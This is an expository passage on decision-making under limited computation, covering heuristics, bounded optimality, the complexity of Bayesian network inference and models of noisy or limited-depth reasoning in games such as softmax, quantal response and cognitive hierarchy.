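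Binz and colleagues offer another account of where heuristics come from, tracing them to partial knowledge of the cues. They built a learning system with no heuristics programmed in, which adapts to many choices in one kind of environment while limiting the computation it uses. Given the ranking of the cues but not their weights, the system learned to rely on the top cue. Given only that every cue pointed in a positive direction, it learned to weight them equally. With neither piece of information, it gave each cue its own weight.

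Most people in their three experiments also used the heuristic that suited the environment. Earlier evidence on whether people use these heuristics is mixed, and most of the support comes from studies in which people had to pay or make an effort to see each cue. In one such study, Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto found that people started by weighing several cues and gradually moved to take-the-best in an environment that rewarded it. A heuristic's good performance in simulations is therefore weak evidence that a particular person uses it.

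### Complex models with little local data

The success of very large models has since weakened the general argument for simplicity. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, including Gigerenzer (2025), conclude that a preference for simple models is not a universal guide to good science. They agree that simplifying assumptions help with noisy data when the assumptions are right and hurt when they are wrong. But they review recent findings that models with more parameters than data points can predict well and are robust to noise, even though such models would usually be expected to have too much variance. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) gives ChatGPT and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as examples of complex models that outperform simpler ones.

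These findings are consistent with the formula for bias, variance and noise, which holds for any model that predicts a number, but they show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to variance. A model with billions of parameters can still give similar predictions when trained on different samples if the training favours simple patterns, as it seems to in neural networks.

Large models can also use what they learned from other data. A clinic with only 20 past cases of a rare disease might once have had to choose between tallying a few symptoms and fitting an unreliable regression. It can now also try a large model trained on the medical literature, which may contain good information about which symptoms matter and in which direction. The clinic should compare all three methods on cases that were not used to develop any of them. It may need new patients, because if doctors have published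 reports of the 20 old cases, the large model may have trained on the answers.

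## Deciding how much to compute

Simple rules such as tallying can predict better than regression when data are scarce, even with unlimited computing power. They may also be worth using because they are quick, and Brown's theorem about Bayes' rule does not account for this advantage.

### The benefit of an answer and the cost of waiting

Horvitz splits the value of running a procedure into two parts. The object-related value, V_o, is the benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as which disease a patient has. The inference-related value, V_i, covers the costs of the reasoning itself, such as delay or a doctor's difficulty in following how the program reached its advice. The overall value depends on both:

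V_c = F(V_o, V_i, φ)

Here φ stands for background information about how the two parts affect each other. F is a subtraction if each minute of delay removes the same amount of value whatever the program finds, and a multiplication if delay removes a fraction of the answer's value.

A more precise answer has object-related value only if it might change a decision. Suppose a program in an intensive care unit has to decide whether to treat a patient for a condition that she has with probability p. Treatment gains 3 if she has it and loses 1 if she doesn't, so treatment is worthwhile when 3p > 1 − p, or p > 0.25. If the program estimates p at 0.6, give or take 0.1, it should stop computing and treat her. If the estimate is 0.3, give or take 0.1, it may be worth computing for a few more seconds.

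Horvitz compares three strategies for such a program. It can estimate the probability from many random simulations, a method that starts slowly but ends up the most precise. It can leave out the less important connections between symptoms and diseases and solve the smaller problem, which gives a fair answer early and then improves little. Or it can apply a stored default rule, which gives an immediate answer that never improves.

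Suppose that, if delay did no harm, the simulation's answer would be worth 30 after one minute, 80 after five and 95 after twenty. The simplified model's answer would be worth 60, 70 and 72 at the same times, and the default rule 40 from the start. How much of this survives depends on the patient. If she is stable, 98% of the value is left after one minute, 90% after five and 60% after twenty. If she is short of oxygen, 80% is left after one minute, 30% after five and nothing after twenty. If her blood pressure is collapsing, 40% is left after one minute and nothing after five. The best that each strategy can achieve is then:

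| Patient | Simulation | Simplified model | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 72 (five minutes) | 63 (five minutes) | 40 |
| Short of oxygen | 24 (one or five minutes) | 48 (one minute) | 40 |
| Blood pressure collapsing | 12 (one minute) | 24 (one minute) | 40 |

Each strategy is best for one of the patients. The default rule has the highest expected utility for the third patient, so Horvitz calls it the "preferred choice" of devout Bayesians.

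The comparison is only as reliable as the designer's estimates of how quickly each strategy's answer improves. If the simulation's answer were worth 65 after five minutes instead of 80, the simplified model would be better for the stable patient too. Strategies also differ in what they can offer if interrupted. A program that gives no answer until it has finished is useless to a doctor who has to act halfway through, so Horvitz looks for methods whose answers improve steadily.

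### How hard exact inference is

Faster computers help, but they don't remove the need for such trade-offs. Many systems store their probabilities in a belief network, also called a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that directly influence it. A network with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many for a computer to add up their probabilities one by one.

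Some networks allow a shortcut. Suppose 100 people pass a message along a line, and you know how often each of them repeats it correctly. You can find the probability that the last person receives the right message in 99 short steps, by working out each person's probability from the previous person's.

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being this simple. To find it, you link any two variables that directly influence the same third one, and ignore the directions of the arrows. You then add links until every loop of four or more variables has a link cutting across it, choosing them to keep the largest group of variables that are all linked to each other as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one. A line has a treewidth of 1, and a square grid of 100 by 100 variables has a treewidth of 100. The standard exact method takes time that grows exponentially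 with treewidth, roughly doubling with each extra unit if the variables are yes-or-no, so it can handle 10,000 variables in a line but not in a square grid.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them, and a quick method for an NP-hard problem would give a quick method for all of them. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that belief networks can encode logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. The encoding has three steps:

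1. Represent each statement in the puzzle by a fair coin toss, with heads for true.
2. For each condition in the puzzle, add a variable that is true when the tosses satisfy it.
3. Add a chain of variables that combines these results, so that the last one is true only if the tosses satisfy every condition.

The probability that the last variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by the number of possible sets of tosses. For example, suppose that Ann or Bob must come to dinner, and that if Ann comes, Cat must come too. Four of the eight possible guest lists meet both conditions, so the probability is 0.5. The probability is 0 exactly when a puzzle has no solution, so a program that could quickly compute exact probabilities in every network could also quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

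Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make inference easier. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a fixed margin of the right probability. (The margin has to be below 0.5, because an answer of 0.5 is never off by more than that.) In 1997, they found a fast randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities, where the direct influences on a variable can't change its probability by too large a factor. Smoking might raise the risk of a disease from 1% to 10%, a factor of ten, but a switch that fully determines whether a lamp is on changes the probability from 0 to 1. The puzzle encoding depends on connections like the switch, and Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard. A designer can therefore consider how close to deterministic the connections in her domain are, as well as how dense they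 are.

### What the refutation of a famous hypothesis changes

Exact inference is quick in belief networks of small treewidth. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argued that no method can quickly handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth, whatever other features of their structure it exploits, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. They showed how to translate a kind of constraint puzzle into a belief network while adding at most a small constant to its treewidth. A quick method for the networks would therefore also solve the puzzles quickly, which Dániel Marx had already proved would contradict the hypothesis.

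That hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each condition mentions three statements. It holds that there is some number c above 0 such that every method for solving puzzles with n statements needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial in the size of the puzzle multiplied by

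2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where O(...) hides a constant factor. This eventually falls below 2^(cn), however small c is. An internal research model at Anthropic found another refutation, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents with a version for the proof checker Lean.

The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues is still correct as an if-then statement, but its assumption is false, so it no longer supports the conclusion that efficient inference needs small treewidth. That conclusion could still be true, since, as Fortnow notes on the Computational Complexity blog, a false hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

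In this case, another proof supports much of the same conclusion without the hypothesis. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, consider networks of yes-or-no variables whose links have no direction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Inference is NP-hard even for networks that you can draw on paper without any links crossing.
2. You can turn a large enough square grid into any such network by deleting variables, deleting links and merging linked variables. You can turn any network of high enough treewidth into that grid in the same way.
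3. You can imitate each of these changes by choosing suitable numbers for the original network. One choice makes a link irrelevant, and another forces two variables to be equal, which has the same effect as merging them.
4. If inference were quick in some family of networks with ever larger treewidth, it would therefore be quick in all the networks of step 1.

The last step works only if the treewidth needed to contain a grid doesn't grow too fast with the size of the grid. This was a conjecture when Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote. *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) reports that Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved it, with a limit of roughly the 98th power of the grid's side. This limit is polynomial, which is enough for the argument. Their work also weakened the other assumption, so it is now enough to assume that some problems in NP have no quick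 randomised algorithm. Most experts believe this, and the events of October 2026 did not disprove it.

Designers can therefore still expect small treewidth to be the only structural feature that guarantees fast exact inference for every choice of probabilities. But a sharper version of the result, in which running time grows exponentially with a power of the treewidth, assumed the refuted hypothesis, so designers no longer have that evidence of how steeply running time must rise.

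The refutation won't speed up any real system. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated from the refutation's settings that the algorithm searches every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 statements and conditions. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The running-time formula suggests why the threshold is so high. Ignoring the hidden constant and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still about 0.31n when n is 2^1024. Computational Complexity adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for some other problems in NP, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

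All these results concern the worst case, but a designer only needs a method that works in her domain. Kwisthout and colleagues mention that people who build belief networks commonly limit how many direct influences each variable has, as a rule of thumb. This often helps, but it doesn't guarantee a small treewidth, since a large grid has a large treewidth even though each variable has few neighbours. It may also leave out real influences, which makes inference faster but the model less accurate.

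### The value of one more computation

When exact inference takes too long, a program has to decide when to stop. The value of a computation is the improvement it should bring to the choice of action, minus its cost:

value of computation = (expected utility of the action chosen afterwards) − (expected utility of the action preferred now) − (cost of the computation)

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in systems that estimate how each computation is likely to affect their choice of action. A computation that can't change that choice has no benefit, however much it improves the system's credences.

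For example, suppose a pumping station has broken down. Given the evidence, the probability that the pump is at fault is 0.7, and the probability that the valve is at fault is 0.3. A repair program can't calculate these figures in the time available, but it can run simulations, called samples, each of which returns the pump with probability 0.7 and the valve with probability 0.3. The program runs some number of samples and sends an engineer to whichever part comes up most often. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

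With no samples, the program guesses and is right half the time. With one sample, it chooses the pump 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, and it chooses the valve 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those. Its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the probability that most of them name the pump is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The accuracy is then 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.614. Exact inference would always choose the pump and be right 70% of the time. If each sample costs 0.03, the results are:

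| Samples | Accuracy | Cost | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.03 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.09 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.15 | 0.485 |

One sample is best. Exact inference would be better if the penalty for its computation were less than 0.15, the penalty for five samples. The three-sample method could skip the third sample whenever the first two agree, which would lower the average number of samples from 3 to 2.42 and raise the method's net value to 0.541, still slightly below that of one sample.

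The first sample's value is 0.58 − 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.05. The second can't improve the choice, since it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so its value is −0.03. Judging computations one at a time can make a program stop too early. If each sample subtracted only 0.01, the second would still have a negative value, and a program that looked one step ahead would stop after the first. But the second and third together would raise accuracy by 0.034 and subtract only 0.02. Looking further ahead can avoid this mistake, but it takes more computation.

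Another problem with the example is that the calculation favouring one sample used the probability of 0.7, and a program that had this figure could send the engineer to the pump without sampling. A designer can avoid this by choosing the same number of samples for every breakdown, which requires knowing how the probabilities vary across the domain but not what they are in any particular case. Suppose the probability that the pump is at fault is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. On average, one sample then gives the right answer 67% of the time, three samples 70%, and exact inference 75%. After subtracting 0.03 per sample, one sample scores 0.637 and three score 0.61, so one is again better.

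### Judging programs instead of acts

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this change of focus into a general definition. They start with perfect rationality. Let an agent function, f, specify an act for everything the agent might have observed so far, and let V(f, **E**) be the average utility it achieves over a set of environments **E**, weighted by how probable they are. A perfectly rational agent has the function

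f* = the f that maximises V(f, **E**), out of all possible functions

Usually no real machine can produce the acts that f* requires in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. A bounded-optimal agent, on a machine M, runs the program

l* = the l that maximises V(l, M, **E**), out of all programs that M can run

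This definition accounts for time, because a program's utility depends on when it answers. Some program always meets the standard. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them has the best average results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian say they aren't yet ready to identify it.

Judging each decision separately, even allowing for the effort of the thinking behind it, ignores the effort of finding out which decision is right. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard of this kind in 1971. Consider a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and drops each letter into a bin. For a letter that belongs in bin 7, the best possible process is to drop it there without reading the postcode. No useful sorting program does this, because a program has to find out which bin is right. A program that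 always chose bin 7 would be perfect for this letter but useless for the rest of the mail. Judging a program on all the mail takes into account the effort of telling letters apart. Russell and Subramanian also point out that designers control programs directly, but control a program's actions only through the program.

They could prove which programs are best for simple machines. Suppose the sorting machine has several procedures, each with a quality q (its expected reward) and a running time t. If the next letter always arrives after a known interval, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. The repair program should choose its number of samples in the same way.

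An uncertain deadline makes it sensible to run several procedures in turn. Russell and Subramanian give an example with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has. If it runs the procedures from quickest to slowest, it has the 0.2 answer from second 2 to second 7 and the 0.5 answer from then on, for an expected value of

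0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

Running the five-second procedure alone gives 0.25 as well. Running the quick procedure first partly protects against an early deadline, but it delays the better answer. If the quick procedure took one second instead of two, running it first would raise the expected value to 0.30.

Bounded optimality makes Lehner's proposal precise when the goal is expected utility. It identifies a best policy for a given machine and domain, and that policy may or may not use Bayes' rule. It shares the proposal's main weakness, which is that the designer has to supply the list of environments and their probabilities. For example, the best program for reading typed postcodes may do very badly on handwritten ones. Russell and Subramanian reduce a different dependence, on time limits, by constructing programs that meet a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, whatever those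 limits are.

### Explaining people by the cost of thinking

Psychologists use similar calculations to explain behaviour. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have done much to develop, a researcher describes a task, assumes which operations the mind can perform and how much time or effort each takes, and works out the best way to use them. If people behave differently, she revises these assumptions and tries again.

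The repair example shows how this can explain an apparent mistake. Suppose a psychologist watches people deal with many identical breakdowns, and they choose the pump 70% of the time. They would be right more often if they always chose it. But people would behave this way if each of them imagined one possible cause and acted on it, which is the best method when each sample carries a penalty of 0.03.

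In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues credit such models with a lot of explanatory power but mention a lingering concern that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain anything as optimal. The repair example is open to this criticism. If a sample costs more than 0.08, guessing is best. One sample is best at costs between about 0.017 and 0.08, three between 0.011 and 0.017, and five between 0.007 and 0.011. Every odd number of samples is best at some cost. A psychologist who chooses the cost after seeing the behaviour can therefore make any of these methods look rational. Anyone who tries to infer another agent's computing budget from its choices has the same problem.

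The theory can fail a test if the psychologist fixes the cost first. Someone who takes one sample must have a cost between 0.017 and 0.08. If a right answer becomes worth ten times as much while her cost stays the same, the theory predicts that she will take at least five samples. If she still takes one, this version of the theory is wrong. A defender could say that her cost has risen because she is tired, but that claim needs its own evidence, such as slower responses on other tasks. Binz and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They varied what people knew about the cues and predicted a different heuristic for each case.

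A successful test would show only that a person's behaviour matches the best use of the operations the psychologist assumed. It would not show that her method is the best available, because there may be better operations that neither of them has thought of.

### Choosing a policy takes computation too

Suppose the repair program takes three samples by default, for a net value of 0.524. Working out that one sample is better would raise the net value by 0.026. If the calculation itself lowers it by 0.03, the program should stay with three. But deciding whether the calculation is worth doing takes another calculation, which also lowers the net value, and so on without end.

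Horvitz noticed this regress and concluded that designers have to limit the effort spent on choosing a strategy, using experience or a rule of thumb. Bhui and colleagues similarly conclude that human minds must have some inflexible core that doesn't evaluate whether to think further. In their view, bounded optimality can only be an approximation.

The regress is less of a problem for a designer than for a program in the middle of a decision, because she can choose a policy once and use it many times. If the effort she puts into her calculation is worth as much as 100 right answers, and the resulting policy saves the equivalent of 0.026 right answers on every breakdown, the savings exceed the effort after about 3,800 breakdowns. She can't decide perfectly how long to spend on the design either, but some wasted effort hardly matters if the system will handle a million breakdowns.

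A more serious difficulty is that there may be too many policies to compare. Suppose a designer wants to give her machine a toolbox of heuristics like the one Gigerenzer and Brighton describe. She has 200 candidate rules and room for 20, and she knows which kinds of problem each rule handles well. There are more than 10²⁷ possible toolboxes, so checking them all at a billion a second would take about 50 billion years. Some methods avoid checking every toolbox, but finding the one that handles the most kinds of problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is quick in every case. The calculation is also based on the assumption that the machine can tell which rule to use on each problem, and the designer has to make sure that it can.

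She can still find a good toolbox quickly by adding one rule at a time, always choosing the one that handles the most kinds of problem not yet covered. At any point, adding all 20 rules from the best possible toolbox would close the gap between her coverage and that toolbox's. At least one of those rules must therefore close at least a twentieth of the gap, and the rule she picks does at least as well. After 20 choices, the gap is at most 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of what it was when her toolbox was empty, so she covers at least 64% as many kinds of problem as the best toolbox does. This guarantee makes the intractability result much less worrying for a designer who only needs a good policy.

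Many psychologists respond to both the regress and the intractability by saying that learning or evolution selects the policy, so nobody has to work out which one to use. For example, rewards could have moved the people in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment towards take-the-best without anyone comparing methods in the abstract. Evolution can do the same over many generations. Bhui and colleagues suggest that a rule that is rigid in one individual may come from a flexible process at a higher level.

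This answers the regress well, since trial and error can improve a policy without calculating whether the improvement is worth seeking. It answers the intractability less well. If no quick method finds the best toolbox in every case, learning and evolution won't reliably find it either, unless they can do something that no computer could quickly simulate. They may still find good toolboxes, as the designer's one-at-a-time method does, or find the best one in environments that make the search easy. So a heuristic isn't necessarily optimal just because it evolved or someone learned it from experience.

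Learning also depends on feedback. Bhui and colleagues contrast "kind" environments, where feedback is prompt, complete and unbiased, with "wicked" ones, where it is late, partial or misleading. A person who gives up on a good method after a few unlucky results stops collecting evidence about it, so she may never discover that it was good.

Even in a kind environment, small differences between policies take a long time to detect. The one-sample and three-sample policies for the pumping station are right 58% and 61.4% of the time. A learner who tried them on separate breakdowns would need about 2,800 trials of each to be reasonably confident that the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra 0.06. Weighting policies by their track record is faster, because it uses every policy's result in every round. But it would have to run both policies on each breakdown, which takes four samples and costs 0.12,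 when the policies differ by only 0.026 overall. It therefore makes sense only for a trial period, after which the system should keep the better policy and stop running the other.

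## Modelling another agent's mistakes as noise or limited depth of reasoning

Many systems have to predict the behaviour of people or programs whose way of reasoning the designer can't choose. For example, a navigation app that recommends a detour has to predict how many drivers will take it. If the app models every driver as picking the fastest route, it will wrongly predict that the slower road will be empty. The designer needs a model that allows for drivers' mistakes.

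### Softmax choice

The simplest such model is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. If option i has utility uᵢ, the probability that the agent chooses it is

P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σ exp(βuⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter β measures how consistently the agent picks better options. When β is 0, every option is equally likely. With utilities of 1 and 0, the agent chooses the better option 73% of the time at a β of 1 and 95% of the time at a β of 3.

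Under softmax, mistakes are rarer when they lose the agent more utility. Suppose 80% of drivers take the faster of two roads when it saves them five minutes, which is odds of 4 to 1. If utility is proportional to time saved, softmax predicts odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, when it saves them ten. The value of β depends on the units of utility, so a β of 1 for utilities in dollars is equivalent to a β of 0.01 for utilities in cents.

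The psychologist Duncan Luce supplied the basis for the formula in 1959 with an axiom. It implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula by assuming that the agent always takes the option that seems best but misjudges each one by a hidden random amount, ε.

1. The agent perceives option i as worth βuᵢ + εᵢ. The errors are independent, and each is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), which is called an extreme-value distribution.
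2. Let Tᵢ = exp(−(βuᵢ + εᵢ)), so that the option with the highest perceived value has the lowest T. The probability that Tᵢ exceeds t is then exp(−t × exp(βuᵢ)). This is also the formula for how long you wait for an event that happens at a constant rate of exp(βuᵢ).
3. When several such events race, the probability that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. This is the softmax formula.

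The "errors" can also be preferences the observer doesn't know about, such as a driver's liking for the coast road. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other justifications, including a model in which an agent spends energy finding out which option is best.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used softmax to model how people interpret someone else's moves. In a treasure hunt game, a player could search for a hidden amulet or, at a lower cost, watch another player who knew where it was. The model treated the other player's steps as softmax choices that usually, but not always, followed the lowest-cost path to a goal. Across the game's levels, its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they did watch. None of the rival models used a different rule for mistakes, so the result shows only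 that softmax was good enough for this task.

### Similar options

Softmax makes implausible predictions when some options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, so she does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Softmax now gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the commuter's chance of driving falls from 50% to 33%. She would more plausibly drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this kind of problem in 1960.

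The mistake comes from the assumption in McFadden's derivation that errors are independent. But anything that makes the commuter misjudge the red bus, such as forgetting how long she waits in the rain, will also affect her judgment of the blue bus.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with paths around an obstacle. When people could choose between one path on the left and an equally long one on the right, 47.5% went left. Another group saw two more paths on the right, close to the first. Softmax predicts that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did.

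Their repair divides each option's weight, exp(βuᵢ), by its total similarity to all the options, including itself. The car resembles only itself, so its total is 1. Each bus has a total of 2, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the buses were only half alike, each would have a total of 1.5, and the car's probability would be 43%. For the paths, the repaired model predicted that 47.5% would still go left. With only 37 people in the second group, the observed 41% is consistent with this prediction, but it is evidence against softmax.

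The designer has to decide which features make options similar, which is easier for buses than for careers. Neither model predicted that people in the experiment would prefer one of the three right-hand paths. When Bobu and colleagues used the models to infer goals from 12 people's demonstrations at once, the repaired model gave less consistent results than softmax.

### Mistakes that all run one way

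A more serious problem is that softmax treats every mistake as random. Suppose a driver believes that the motorway is the fastest way to work. It used to be, but roadworks have made the back road ten minutes faster. She takes the motorway on 90% of mornings. With utilities based on actual travel times, softmax can never give the worse option a probability above 50%, so the best fit is a β of 0, which predicts that she takes each route half the time. If the designer applies the same β to her other decisions, the model will predict that she also chooses her lunch at random. A model that included her false belief could predict both the 90% and her switch to the back road once she hears about the roadworks.

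The designer can also mistake a preference for noise. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot, and each player earns most by giving nothing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that people start by giving about half. If the designer assumes that players value only money, a softmax model treats these gifts as errors, although many players probably care about fairness.

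Softmax therefore suits domains where the designer knows roughly what people want and believe, where the options are distinct, and where mistakes come from many small causes that don't push in the same direction.

### When the players respond to each other

In a game, a player's best choice depends on what the other players do. Suppose Ann and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins $4 if both choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. If their choices differ, Bob wins $1.

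The standard prediction is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given the other's strategy. Here, Bob chooses heads 20% of the time, which gives Ann an expected $0.80 whatever she does. Ann chooses heads 50% of the time, so Bob's expected payoff is also the same whatever he does. Oddly, Ann's strategy doesn't depend on the size of her own prize. If the $4 became $400, Bob would choose heads less often, but Ann would still choose heads half the time.

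Quantal response equilibrium adds softmax errors to this picture. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that players respond noisily to one another but have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each option. If Ann chooses heads with probability p and Bob with probability q, Ann expects 4q from heads and 1 − q from tails, while Bob expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails. The two probabilities must therefore satisfy

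p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p)))

You can solve these by starting with 50% for both players, calculating each player's noisy response, and repeating until the numbers stop changing. At a β of 1, Ann chooses heads 72% of the time and Bob 39%. Ann now favours heads because of her larger prize, as one would expect of a real person. As β grows, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium.

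In experiments with games of this kind, people depart systematically from the Nash prediction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, report that quantal response explains the data very well if the players are also averse to risk. Their estimates of risk aversion were stable from game to game and close to those from auctions and lottery choices, so the added parameter probably describes something real and doesn't just improve the fit, as any extra parameter would.

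If the errors may have different distributions for different options, though, quantal response can fit any pattern of choices in any single game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, but a player chooses B 90% of the time. An analyst could say that the player underestimates A by 2 with 90% probability and overestimates it by 18 with 10% probability. These errors average zero and reproduce the choices exactly.

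The softmax version with a single β is much more restrictive, because it requires the same error distribution for every option. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) places restrictions directly on how players respond to payoffs. For example, a better option must always be more likely to be chosen than a worse one, which rules out the story about A and B.

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players have correct beliefs about how others behave, so it is more plausible for players who have had time to learn this, such as regular bidders in an auction, than for people playing a game for the first time.

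### Guessing two thirds of the average

Another approach drops the assumption of correct beliefs. Its best-known example is a game in which everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody should guess more than 66.7. If everyone realises this, nobody should guess more than 44.4, and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. The economist John Maynard Keynes described the stock market as a similar contest, in which people try to predict what others expect others to think.

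In level-k models, players take only a few steps of this reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses at random, so the average guess is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what the players believe. In their model, a player who takes k steps knows that the others take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps, and knows their relative numbers. The proportion of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

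f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. At a τ of 1.5, there are 1.5 one-step players for every zero-step player. A two-step player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7.

| Steps | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
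| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The average guess in the cognitive hierarchy model is 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. Players who think further ahead get closer to it. In the level-k model, by contrast, a player who reasons ten steps ahead guesses less than 1 and loses to a level-2 player.

### Who guesses what

Groups playing for the first time typically average between 20 and 35. Camerer and colleagues collected results from many kinds of people and found the τ that best matched each group's average:

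| Group | Average guess | Fitted τ |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The researchers chose τ to match these averages, so the spread of the guesses is a better test of the model. The model does less well on this test with the more sophisticated groups. For the newspaper readers, it predicts a standard deviation of 10.6 and a most common guess of 24, but the actual figures were 20.2 and 1. Many readers evidently worked out the equilibrium and assumed that everyone else had too. The game theorists' most common guess was 0, although two thirds of their average was about 13.

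A low guess therefore reflects a person's opinion of the other players as well as her own ability. Guesses may also depend on the stakes. In a variant with an equilibrium of 72, τ was about twice as high when the prize was $4 per person as when it was $1, although only 14 people played for the larger prize.

The two-player version exposes another weakness. The lower number always wins, because two thirds of the average is always closer to it. Anyone who takes even one step in the cognitive hierarchy should therefore guess 0, but far fewer people do than the model predicts. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) also applies the formula 50 × (2/3)^k to this version and would count a guess of 33.3 as level 1, even though 33.3 isn't the best response to a random opponent here. Someone who guesses it has probably done the multiplication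 without noticing that her own number affects the average, which is a different kind of mistake from stopping her reasoning too soon.

### Tests on many games

A designer needs a model that works on games it wasn't fitted to. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from four sets of games and used it to predict a fifth, repeating this for each of their five sets. The cognitive hierarchy model had a lower squared error than the Nash equilibrium in all five. Its advantage was large in one set of simple matrix games (0.034 against 0.204) and tiny in a market-entry game (0.0046 against 0.0049), where people played close to equilibrium.

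They also calculated how much extra money a player could make by responding to each model's forecasts. A player responding to the cognitive hierarchy's forecasts would gain between 17% and 71% of what they would gain by knowing exactly how often people chose each option. For the Nash equilibrium, the range was a 4% loss to a 39% gain. The cognitive hierarchy failed badly in three games where many people played the equilibrium strategy, although no number of reasoning steps leads to it.

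Camerer and colleagues suggested a τ of 1.5 for new games. But Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, found a best value between 0.51 and 0.59 in 13,863 choices from 142 games. At 0.55, 58% of players would choose at random, and the average in the guessing game would be 42.5, higher than any group's in the table. The low value probably reflects mistakes by players who do reason, rather than most people failing to think at all. Only zero-step players choose at random in the cognitive hierarchy, so the model can account for other players' mistakes only with a lower τ.

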